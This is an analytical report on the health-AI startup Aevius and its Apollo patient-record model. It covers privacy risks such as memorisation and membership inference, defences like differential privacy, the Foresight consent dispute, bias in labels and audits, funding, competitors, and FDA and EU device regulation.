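The effect varied a lot by method. In emergency department records, a patient's older data significantly changed the prediction for 2.25% of later records with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, but for only 0.12% with a neural network. The extra missed diagnoses were few, and they occurred in a simulation.

This complicates the use of Apollo at Mass General Brigham. Apollo's test patients were not in its training data, but many of the patients it would be used for on the wards were, so the held-out scores can't be used to detect this problem. The health system has an unusually good way to check for it if it kept a list of the 1.4 million held-out patients. In a silent run, it could compare Apollo's accuracy for those patients with its accuracy for similar patients from the training data, especially on new diagnoses.

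### Defences and their costs

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and addresses, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small. An unusual series of illnesses can identify a patient even without a name. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that it is legally uncertain how the HIPAA rules apply when a model reproduces a patient's history.

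Removing identifiers from notes is also error-prone. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which one trained model found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. Software that removes too much can change clinically relevant facts, according to *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025). For example, a tool that mistakes "Parkinson" for a surname could delete a diagnosis. De-identification also makes it harder for a hospital to tell which returning patients were in the training data.

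Keeping the model inside the hospital limits who can query it but doesn't stop leaks between patients. Tonekaboni and Stempfle describe a hypothetical writing tool that inserts one patient's name and a phone number into another patient's discharge note. For Aevius, local installation would mean maintaining a separate copy at each hospital, and drug companies would need an indirect way to use the model. Federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, doesn't protect against membership inference because the attack targets the finished model.

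Developers can also keep raw data away from a model's transformer, which in designs like Apollo's needs only the encoders' vectors. If the encoders and the transformer run on separate systems, someone who broke into the transformer's system would find no readable notes or scans. A transformer that produces only vectors also can't reproduce a note as text. But the vectors still contain information about diagnoses, the encoders may have memorised notes, and membership inference requires only the model's outputs.

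Differential privacy is different because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training datasets that differ only in one patient, $M$ the training procedure and $A$ any set of possible results. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) gives the condition:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. If a result has a 10% chance without a patient's data, adding the data can raise that chance to at most about 11% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 27% when $\varepsilon = 1$. Developers achieve this protection by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise.

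The strength of the protection depends heavily on whether an "example" is one record or one patient. In the study of returning patients, protecting single records left significant memorisation even at $\varepsilon = 1$. Protecting whole patients nearly eliminated it, with at most two later records affected at any setting, but the researchers did this by keeping only one record per patient. That would defeat the purpose of a model like Apollo, which has about 3,500 records per patient. Better methods might keep more of the history, but the researchers describe patient-level protection at scale as an open problem.

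The loss of accuracy depends on the task. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), differential privacy lowered the AUROC only from 0.898 to 0.896, though training took about four times as long. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), the best private model at $\varepsilon = 2$ assigned diagnosis codes to notes with an F1 score of 0.26, half the 0.52 of a model without protection. F1 is high when a model finds most of the right codes and adds few wrong ones. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found that the method can also widen gaps between demographic groups. This is plausible because capping and noise remove signal that comes from a few unusual patients. Hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy, according to Physics World (2026).

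Limits on queries are the easiest defence to put in place. A hospital can cap the number of requests, log them and filter the outputs. These measures help against someone who tries to extract many records, but much less against someone with a single target, because the membership test in the *Nature* audit needed only one prediction for the target record. Filters also leave the memorised data in the model. Strict limits would hinder Aevius's plan for many tools and AI agents to use one representation.

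### Consent and the Foresight project

Even if a model never leaks patient data, patients may not have agreed to let it train on their records. Under HIPAA, a hospital doesn't have to ask patients before sharing de-identified records, even with a company. Models are usually trained under broad consent or a waiver, and patients rarely learn that a particular model used their data, as Knolle and colleagues note.

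There is a reasonable case for this, because asking millions of people individually is impractical and a model trained only on those who answer may work worse for everyone else. The objection is that people who agreed to medical research did not necessarily agree to have their records used in a commercial product. They may also be unable to withdraw fully, because deleting a record doesn't remove its influence from a trained model.

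This dispute can stop a model, as happened with England's Foresight project. Foresight learns to predict the next event in a patient's history. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified data from about 57 million people, using Meta's Llama 2.

A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) objected that the two bodies had not known that data from general practitioners (GPs), collected for Covid-19 research, would train an AI model (Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*). The committee also questioned whether the project was lawful (Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*). In June 2025, RCGP (2025) reported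 that the committee had called for a pause and for NHS England to refer itself to the data regulator. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, stressed that GPs are "data controllers", which makes them legally responsible for their patients' records. NHS England then paused the project.

The project's supporters argued that it had strong safeguards and a public purpose. The model stayed inside NHS England's secure data environment, and NHS England linked it to Covid-19 by describing its aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* suggests that the model could identify opportunities for early treatment that might save lives. These are good answers to a worry about leaks, but the doctors mainly objected to a new use of data they had provided for another purpose.

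NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still listed the project as "currently paused" in a copy from July 2026. Tensions over data have not eased. In May 2026, as part of a contract dispute, the BMA urged GPs not to share patient data outside their practices (Tonkin, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*, 2026). It also cited concern about the technology company Palantir and reports of breaches at UK Biobank. The government is now consulting GPs on how the health service uses patient data, according to NHS England's *Engagement with GP and Practice Managers* (2026).

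Foresight was a university project run on public infrastructure, so a commercial product could draw stronger objections. Because the terms between Aevius and Mass General Brigham are not public, patients can't tell whether the company may use their records, whether the health system would profit from it, or whether they could opt out.

### How unequal care distorts the labels

A model learns from recorded diagnoses, and people with poor access to care are less likely to have their illnesses recorded. If two groups have the same rate of kidney disease but one sees doctors less often, a smaller share of that group's cases is likely to be recorded.

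| | Good access | Poor access |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have kidney disease | 100 | 100 |
| Have a recorded diagnosis | 90 | 50 |
| Average risk the model learns | 9% | 5% |

If the model can distinguish the groups, for example by the number of appointments, it will underestimate the second group's risk by half. A clinic that invites patients with a predicted risk above 7% might then invite mostly people from the first group.

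An ordinary audit would miss this because its labels have the same gap, so the model would seem perfectly calibrated for both groups. The audit could also penalise a better model. If a perfect model flagged exactly the 100 sick patients in each group, the audit would count ten false alarms in the first group and 50 in the second. To find the problem, researchers need an outcome that doesn't depend on access, such as a blood test given to everyone in a study.

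This kind of error has affected real patients. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* cites a study in *Science* of an algorithm that many American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were significantly less likely than white patients to get a referral. The algorithm used predicted spending as a measure of illness, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

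### Audits of accuracy by group

Chest X-ray models miss disease more often in women, young people, Black patients and people with low incomes, according to research cited in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026). Models of whole records seem to have been studied less for accuracy gaps than for privacy. The clearest figures on correcting such gaps come from *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), which studies a simpler model that screens for heart disease using survey answers. The researchers first used one risk threshold for everyone, then a separate one for each group.

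| | Gap in sensitivity between groups | Gap in share of alarms that are right | Overall specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, one threshold | 60 points | 2 points | 68% |
| Age, separate thresholds | 7 points | 15 points | 56% |
| Race, one threshold | 24 points | 8 points | 68% |
| Race, separate thresholds | 8 points | 16 points | 68% |

Separate thresholds greatly reduced the gaps in sensitivity, the share of sick people the model finds. Setting them by race barely changed the total number of false alarms, but setting them by age raised false alarms from about 316 to 441 per 1,000 healthy people. Heart disease is rare in young people, so finding the few who have it produces many false alarms. With both race and age, the share of alarms that were correct became more unequal between groups. A hospital has to decide which gap matters more. If the follow-up test is cheap, the gap in missed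 cases probably matters more.

Recalibration, which adjusts predicted risks to match observed rates, is a less dependable fix. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an audit method covering race, sex, age and 12 social factors such as insurance and housing, compared ways of recalibrating on synthetic patients. The method that calibrated better had no clear effect on fairness on average, and its results varied widely.

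Insurers are among Aevius's intended customers, and one audit covers a tool made for them. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) tested Anterior's own model for deciding whether a health plan should approve a treatment. Differences in error rates by sex, age and income were well within the 5-point limit that Anterior had set in advance. Some racial groups had too few patients to support a firm conclusion about race. The audit counted an error whenever the model disagreed with human reviewers, so it could not detect a bias that the model and the reviewers shared.

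Combining an audit's results across groups can also hide gaps. If a model's error rate is 2 points above average for one group and 2 points below for another, the differences average to zero. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025), a paper on a multimodal record model, avoids this by ignoring the sign of each difference when it combines groups. Aevius's customers would learn more from the figures for each group, including the number of patients who had the outcome, since a small gap based on 20 cases could easily be due to chance.

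## Buyers, competitors and the rules for selling the product

Funding rounds reflect what investors expect, and sales reflect what customers think they need, but neither shows that a model helps patients. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model, which then did badly in outside tests.

### How far $22 million goes

The closest comparison is probably Sophont, which also builds foundation models that combine pathology slides, scans, notes and test results. Sophont raised a seed round of $9.22 million in September 2025 (Chowdhry (2025), in *Sophont*), so Aevius raised 2.4 times as much. The Aevius founders had already sold a company, which may explain much of the difference. Evidium, another medical AI company, also raised $22 million, but as a Series A, the round that normally follows the seed (Pennic (2025), in *Evidium Raises $22M to Scale Computational Medical Knowledge*).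 Axios (2026) reported a much larger seed round of $50 million for Radical Numerics, a research lab that builds AI for biological data.

These deals made the news, so they are a poor guide to the typical round. The research firm Rock Health counted 497 US digital health deals in 2024, worth $10.1 billion in total, or about $20 million per deal. That average is two years old and covers all stages, but Aevius's first round appears to have been about as large as an average deal for companies that were mostly further along.

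Aevius has not disclosed its spending, so how long the $22 million will last can only be estimated. If it employs 30 people at $20,000 a month each, including taxes and benefits, and spends another $300,000 a month on computing, data and everything else, its total spending would be $900,000 a month. The money would then last just over 24 months, until about the end of 2028. At $600,000 a month it would last about three years, and at $1.5 million a month, less than 15 months.

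Start-ups usually begin raising their next round at least six months before the money runs out. If Aevius spends $900,000 a month, it would therefore want persuasive results by about spring 2028. That would be enough time to test a tool for selecting trial patients or forecasts of readmission within 30 days, but not to finish a silent run of a three-year forecast.

### What each buyer would pay for

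#### Hospitals

Hospitals have the richest data of the three types of buyer, including notes, scans and slides, but their records often miss care that patients get elsewhere. Hospitals might pay for readmission forecasts, lists of patients who need follow-up, or help enrolling patients in clinical trials.

The financial case for preventing illness is weaker than the medical one. A hospital paid for each treatment loses money by preventing heart failure, and most of the savings go to the insurer. The financial case is stronger when the hospital receives a fixed sum per patient. It is also stronger for preventing readmissions, because Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, can cut its payments to hospitals that have too many.

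A sensible hospital would ask Aevius to test the model on records of the hospital's past patients, then run it on current patients without showing staff the output. It would also ask how many alerts staff would get and how much work its engineers would have to do to connect the model.

#### Insurers

An insurer receives claims from every hospital its members use, but a claim seldom includes the doctor's notes or an image. Aevius's ability to process tissue slides is therefore worth little to an insurer unless hospitals agree to share their slides.

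Insurers already forecast costs, so they would want evidence that better forecasts save money. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 people will develop heart failure. Suppose a prevention programme costs $500 per person, prevents a fifth of the cases it reaches and saves $30,000 per prevented case.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People in the programme | 2,120 | 590 |
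| Future cases among them | 160 | 101 |
| Cost of the programme | $1,060,000 | $295,000 |
| Savings from prevented cases | $960,000 | $606,000 |
| Net result | −$100,000 | +$311,000 |

The insurer loses money at one threshold and makes money at the other with the same model. The savings may also take years to arrive, and by then some members will have moved to another insurer.

Proof that a programme lowers costs should come from a randomised comparison. People with unusually high costs in one year tend to have lower costs in the next, whether or not anyone helps them. If a programme enrols the most expensive members, a before-and-after comparison of their costs will make it look successful even if it does nothing.

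#### Drug companies

Drug companies hold detailed data from their own trials but usually have to license ordinary patients' records. They could use Aevius's models to find trial participants, choose people at high risk of an outcome, or search for biomarkers.

The sums can be much larger here. In the earlier example of a heart failure trial, choosing high-risk patients cut the number of participants from 8,500 to about 1,000. At an assumed $10,000 per participant, that saves about $75 million, before the cost of finding these patients. A trial restricted to high-risk patients may support using the drug only in similar patients, which might reduce later sales.

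A drug company can check a recruitment tool fairly quickly by counting the eligible patients it finds that other methods missed, and how many of them enrol. But the company can't normally look up and phone a hospital's patients itself, so Aevius would need hospitals to take part. There is also competition for this work. AstraZeneca, which bought the founders' last company, already uses AI to find trial patients, Dina notes.

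I still expect drug companies to be the easiest first customers, because they can measure the benefit soonest and many of their uses don't need regulatory clearance.

### The main competitors

Knit Health is the new company most similar to Aevius. Scientists from the University of California, Berkeley founded it in 2025, and a $35 million round in November 2026 brought its total funding to $46.6 million. According to Dina, its Med-BEAM model learned from billions of health care decisions and hundreds of millions of patient records. Knit argues that much of what matters never gets into the notes and appears only in orders, referrals and diagnoses, while Aevius puts more emphasis on notes, images and genomes.

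Knit reports that Med-BEAM was up to four times as accurate as models from the leading AI laboratories at predicting clinical actions, and up to 250 times cheaper. These figures probably come from the most favourable comparisons. A fourfold lead could mean 40% accuracy against 10%, or 4% against 1%.

The cost claim matters most for a system that updates often. If a general model costs 50 cents to read one patient's record, rereading 100,000 records every day costs about $18 million a year. At 1/250 of that price, it costs $73,000. Aevius could make a similar argument for its reusable representation, though it hasn't published any costs.

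Predicting clinical actions is also different from predicting what is good for the patient. Knit's chief executive, Jonathan Kolstad, complains that care depends too much on which doctor a patient sees. A model trained to predict doctors' decisions will also learn their habits. Knit says that it checks predictions against clinical outcomes and that Med-BEAM shows how different treatments could change a patient's course. The second claim is causal, so a good score for predicting the next order would not support it.

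Kolstad told Healthcare Dive that many hospitals are interested (Parduhn (2026), in *Knit Health CEO on the AI startup building healthcare’s connective tissue*). Hospitals can express interest without buying, so a list of paying customers would be stronger evidence of demand. Knit is starting with health systems and plans wider uses later.

Tempus is a bigger threat in cancer. This listed company sells genetic tests to doctors and licenses de-identified patient data to drug companies, so each test it sells can add to its data. In April 2025 it announced an agreement to build a cancer foundation model with AstraZeneca and the drug developer Pathos. The agreement included $200 million in fees for data and model development, about nine times Aevius's seed round. Later that year Tempus bought Paige, whose prostate cancer software was the first AI pathology product that the US Food and Drug Administration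 (FDA) authorised. Tempus already has the data, the customers and experience with the regulator, though Aevius's founders may be able to build better models.

Two general AI laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, launched products for health care organisations in January 2026. Their models are more flexible than record models because they don't need to have trained on a hospital's records. The customer can supply a record along with the question. Published comparisons between the two kinds of model mostly used much older language models, so Aevius would have to run new comparisons.

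Free products add to the pressure on prices. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' medical questions, offers three new models free to US clinicians. The perfect score was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so it is weak evidence of an ability to forecast which of 10,000 patients will develop heart failure. But a hospital may resist paying much for such forecasts if its doctors already get another kind of AI advice free.

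| | Data | Main product | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aevius | not disclosed | reusable patient representation | none for the product; held-out tests of Apollo |
| Knit Health | decisions and long-term patient records | forecasts of the care a patient will need | its own comparison with general models |
| Epic | structured records, 118 million patients in its scaling study | record software with built-in forecasts | held-out tests; outside tests of older models |
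| Tempus | cancer records, genetic tests, slides | tests, data licences and models | FDA authorisations for particular products |
| General AI laboratories | broad text and images, plus whatever the customer supplies | general assistants and agents | exam scores; studies of mostly older models |

### Epic's advantage and the case for an independent supplier

Epic's strongest advantage over Aevius is that many hospitals already run on its software. Their records are in Epic's system, so a forecast can use a new blood test as soon as it arrives and appear on the screen where the doctor is already working. These hospitals have already signed a contract with Epic and checked its security. Epic can include a forecast in a larger package at little extra cost.

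Aevius would have to negotiate access, translate local codes, receive updates reliably and send its results back into the record. US law bars health-record vendors from unreasonably blocking the exchange of health data, but lawful access can still be slow and expensive. A hospital that wants an ordinary readmission score would find switching worth the trouble only if Epic's score were considerably worse than Aevius's.

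An independent company has a stronger case where the useful data sit outside the main patient record. Hospitals often keep slide images and raw genetic data in separate systems. Drug companies also want to search records across hospitals that use different software, and insurers need to combine data from all of them. A supplier that isn't tied to one record system could serve these customers more easily.

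Abridge has shown that an independent company can win hospitals as customers. Its software listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. In *Context-Aware Clinical Intelligence Available to Every Clinician at Partner Health Systems*, the company reports having more than 300 large US health systems as customers. It also reports that its decision support expanded to nearly half a million clinicians within months. Hospitals may be slower to trust Aevius, because doctors can judge a draft note the same day but would have to wait three years to check a three-year forecast.

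Abridge is also becoming a competitor. In June 2026 it announced a platform that lets health systems work with insurers and life sciences companies, the same three groups Aevius wants to serve (Abridge, 2026). Aevius could try to sell its representation to companies like Abridge instead of competing with them to supply the software doctors use.

### When software is a medical device

In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, but it shows companies how the agency interprets this exemption. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and makes a small correction to the one issued on 6 January. The agency's website lists it as final.

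To qualify for the exemption, a software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace or a genetic sequence.
2. It uses medical information of the kind that doctors use in care, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
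4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

Under the first two criteria, whether software is a device can depend on the form in which it receives a fact. Software may use a radiologist's written report of a suspicious lump, but software that finds the lump in the image is a device. A single blood sugar result is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA also counts a series of heart-damage tests over 24 hours as a pattern, yet one of its examples of exempt software interprets daily blood chemistry results. Aevius's long histories of routine clinic tests would probably be acceptable under this rule, but hourly ward measurements would not.

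#### What changed in January 2026

The biggest change is to the rules for software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, software that produced a risk score for a particular disease didn't qualify for the exemption. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

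Lawyers have warned against reading too much into this policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate" and that the policy does not cover all single recommendations. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the new examples don't mean that risk scores are always permissible. Because the policy is a choice not to enforce, the FDA could reverse it without a new law.

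The guidance also now lets exempt software use medical information that doctors don't commonly discuss, provided that well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance. This could help a model that uses unusual facts from a record, but only if their relevance is well supported.

Software that supports urgent decisions remains under FDA oversight. The agency has moved its discussion of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, on the grounds that a hurried doctor has no time to check the software's reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision is "time critical", and that the guidance leaves questions about AI unanswered. A prediction for the next 24 hours clearly counts as urgent in the FDA's examples. A three-year forecast probably doesn't, but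 a 30-day forecast is harder to classify.

### The rules applied to three of Aevius's uses

#### Selecting patients for a trial

The guidance has no example of software that finds trial participants. A tool that searches records for people who may meet the entry criteria, and gives research staff the list to check, is probably not a device, because it doesn't diagnose anyone or recommend treatment.

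That could change if the software decided who could join a trial. If a cancer trial admits only patients whose tumours have a certain feature, and a model decides from the slide whether the feature is present, the model is acting as a diagnostic test. The trial's organisers might then need FDA permission to use it, even for research. Aevius could avoid this by using the model only to suggest which patients to test, and leaving the decision to an established laboratory test.

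#### Forecasting an outcome for a clinician

The same forecast can fall on either side of the line depending on its inputs and how soon the outcome might occur. These are my readings of the guidance for four versions of a heart risk forecast, assuming that a doctor sees the result:

| Version | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Three-year risk from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test, with the reasons shown | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
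| Three-year risk from a representation of codes, test results and notes | unclear; depends mainly on the explanation and the inputs |
| Three-year risk from a representation that includes slides or a genome | regulated device |
| Risk in the next 24 hours, from any data | regulated device |

The third row is a serious problem for Aevius, because combining specialised data is a large part of its sales pitch. In an almost identical example in the FDA's guidance, software that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant can avoid enforcement, but the agency would regulate it if it also used medical images, or genomic data not well understood and accepted for that purpose. Giving the prediction head only a vector would probably not avoid regulation, since the software as a whole still analyses the image.

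Aevius could offer a second representation that leaves out images and genetic sequences. In the studies of intensive care patients, notes improved accuracy more than chest X-rays did, so the loss of accuracy might be small for some questions, but it could be much larger for cancer.

The second row is uncertain because of the fourth criterion. The FDA describes a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its use isn't urgent and its purpose is clear, but the agency still considers it a device because the doctor can't tell exactly which information the software used, which variables mattered most, or whether the training and test data were independent and resembled the doctor's own patients.

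A vector of several hundred unlabelled numbers would have the same problem. Aevius could show the entries that contributed most to each forecast, along with results for similar patients and a warning about missing data. I think this might be enough when a forecast rests on a few familiar facts, but it would be less convincing when the forecast combines small contributions from 3,500 records, many with no established connection to the disease.

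Insurers may face fewer of these questions because the Cures Act separately exempts administrative software, including tools that predict future use of care from past claims. A forecast of an insurer's total costs could fall under that exemption, but software that tells a doctor which member needs treatment is closer to medical decision support.

#### Analysing an image

Software that examines a pathology slide to detect cancer or grade its severity is the clearest case of a medical device, because the FDA counts these slides as medical images. It is a device even if a pathologist makes the final decision.

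Aevius would then normally need the FDA's permission before selling the tool for patient care. If a similar product is already on the market, the company can apply for clearance by showing that its own is as safe and effective. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can use a route called De Novo, as Paige's did. The founders' research is a good start, but the FDA would want evidence for the exact product and its intended use, including results from hospitals with different slide scanners.

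### One model with many uses

The FDA judges each software function separately. If hospitals built 20 tools on one Aevius representation, some could be regulated as devices and others could be exempt. When a product mixes the two, the agency reviews the device functions and considers how the rest of the product might affect them.

Sharing one representation makes updates harder, because retraining the model could change the results of every regulated tool built on it. A company can ask the FDA to approve in advance a plan that sets out what it may change and how it will test the result. For Aevius, such a plan would have to include refitting and retesting the prediction heads. Keeping an old version of the model running for regulated tools might be simpler.

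It is also unclear who would be responsible if Aevius supplied the representation and a hospital fitted the prediction head. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. His proposal might cover Apollo at Mass General Brigham, but it is less clear whether it would cover a product that Aevius sold to other hospitals.

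The FDA is considering another approach that could suit a supplier like Aevius. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). One proposal would let the maker of an underlying model voluntarily give the agency confidential information about it, which the FDA could use when reviewing another company's device (described in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026)). A device maker could then build on Aevius's model without Aevius having to disclose all of that information to the device maker.

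The discussion paper would also sort devices by how independently they act and how much harm an error could do, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the idea. An AI agent that used a forecast to order a drug would score high on both measures, while a ranked list based on the same forecast and checked by a nurse would score low on independence.

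These are only proposals. The FDA has received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice (RAPS's *GenAI*), sent by patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). It's uncertain whether "generative AI" would include Aevius's product. A model that simulates a patient's future events seems to fit the term better than one that only produces a vector for a prediction head, even if both forecast the same disease.

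### Europe

European Union law is less favourable to medical forecasts. Its definition of a medical device explicitly includes products for predicting disease, and an independent body must usually assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment before it can be sold. The EU has no broad exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Its AI Act adds requirements for many of these devices, though the EU has been revising the timetable. A tool that only helps research staff search for trial participants may fall outside the device rules, as in the United States.

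### What Aevius plans to do

Aevius does not appear to have announced any application to the FDA or a European body, or said which uses of its models it considers medical devices. The launch coverage doesn't mention regulatory work either. Pennic lists medical images among the data the models use, so whether they count as medical devices will be hard to avoid addressing if the company sells forecasts to doctors.
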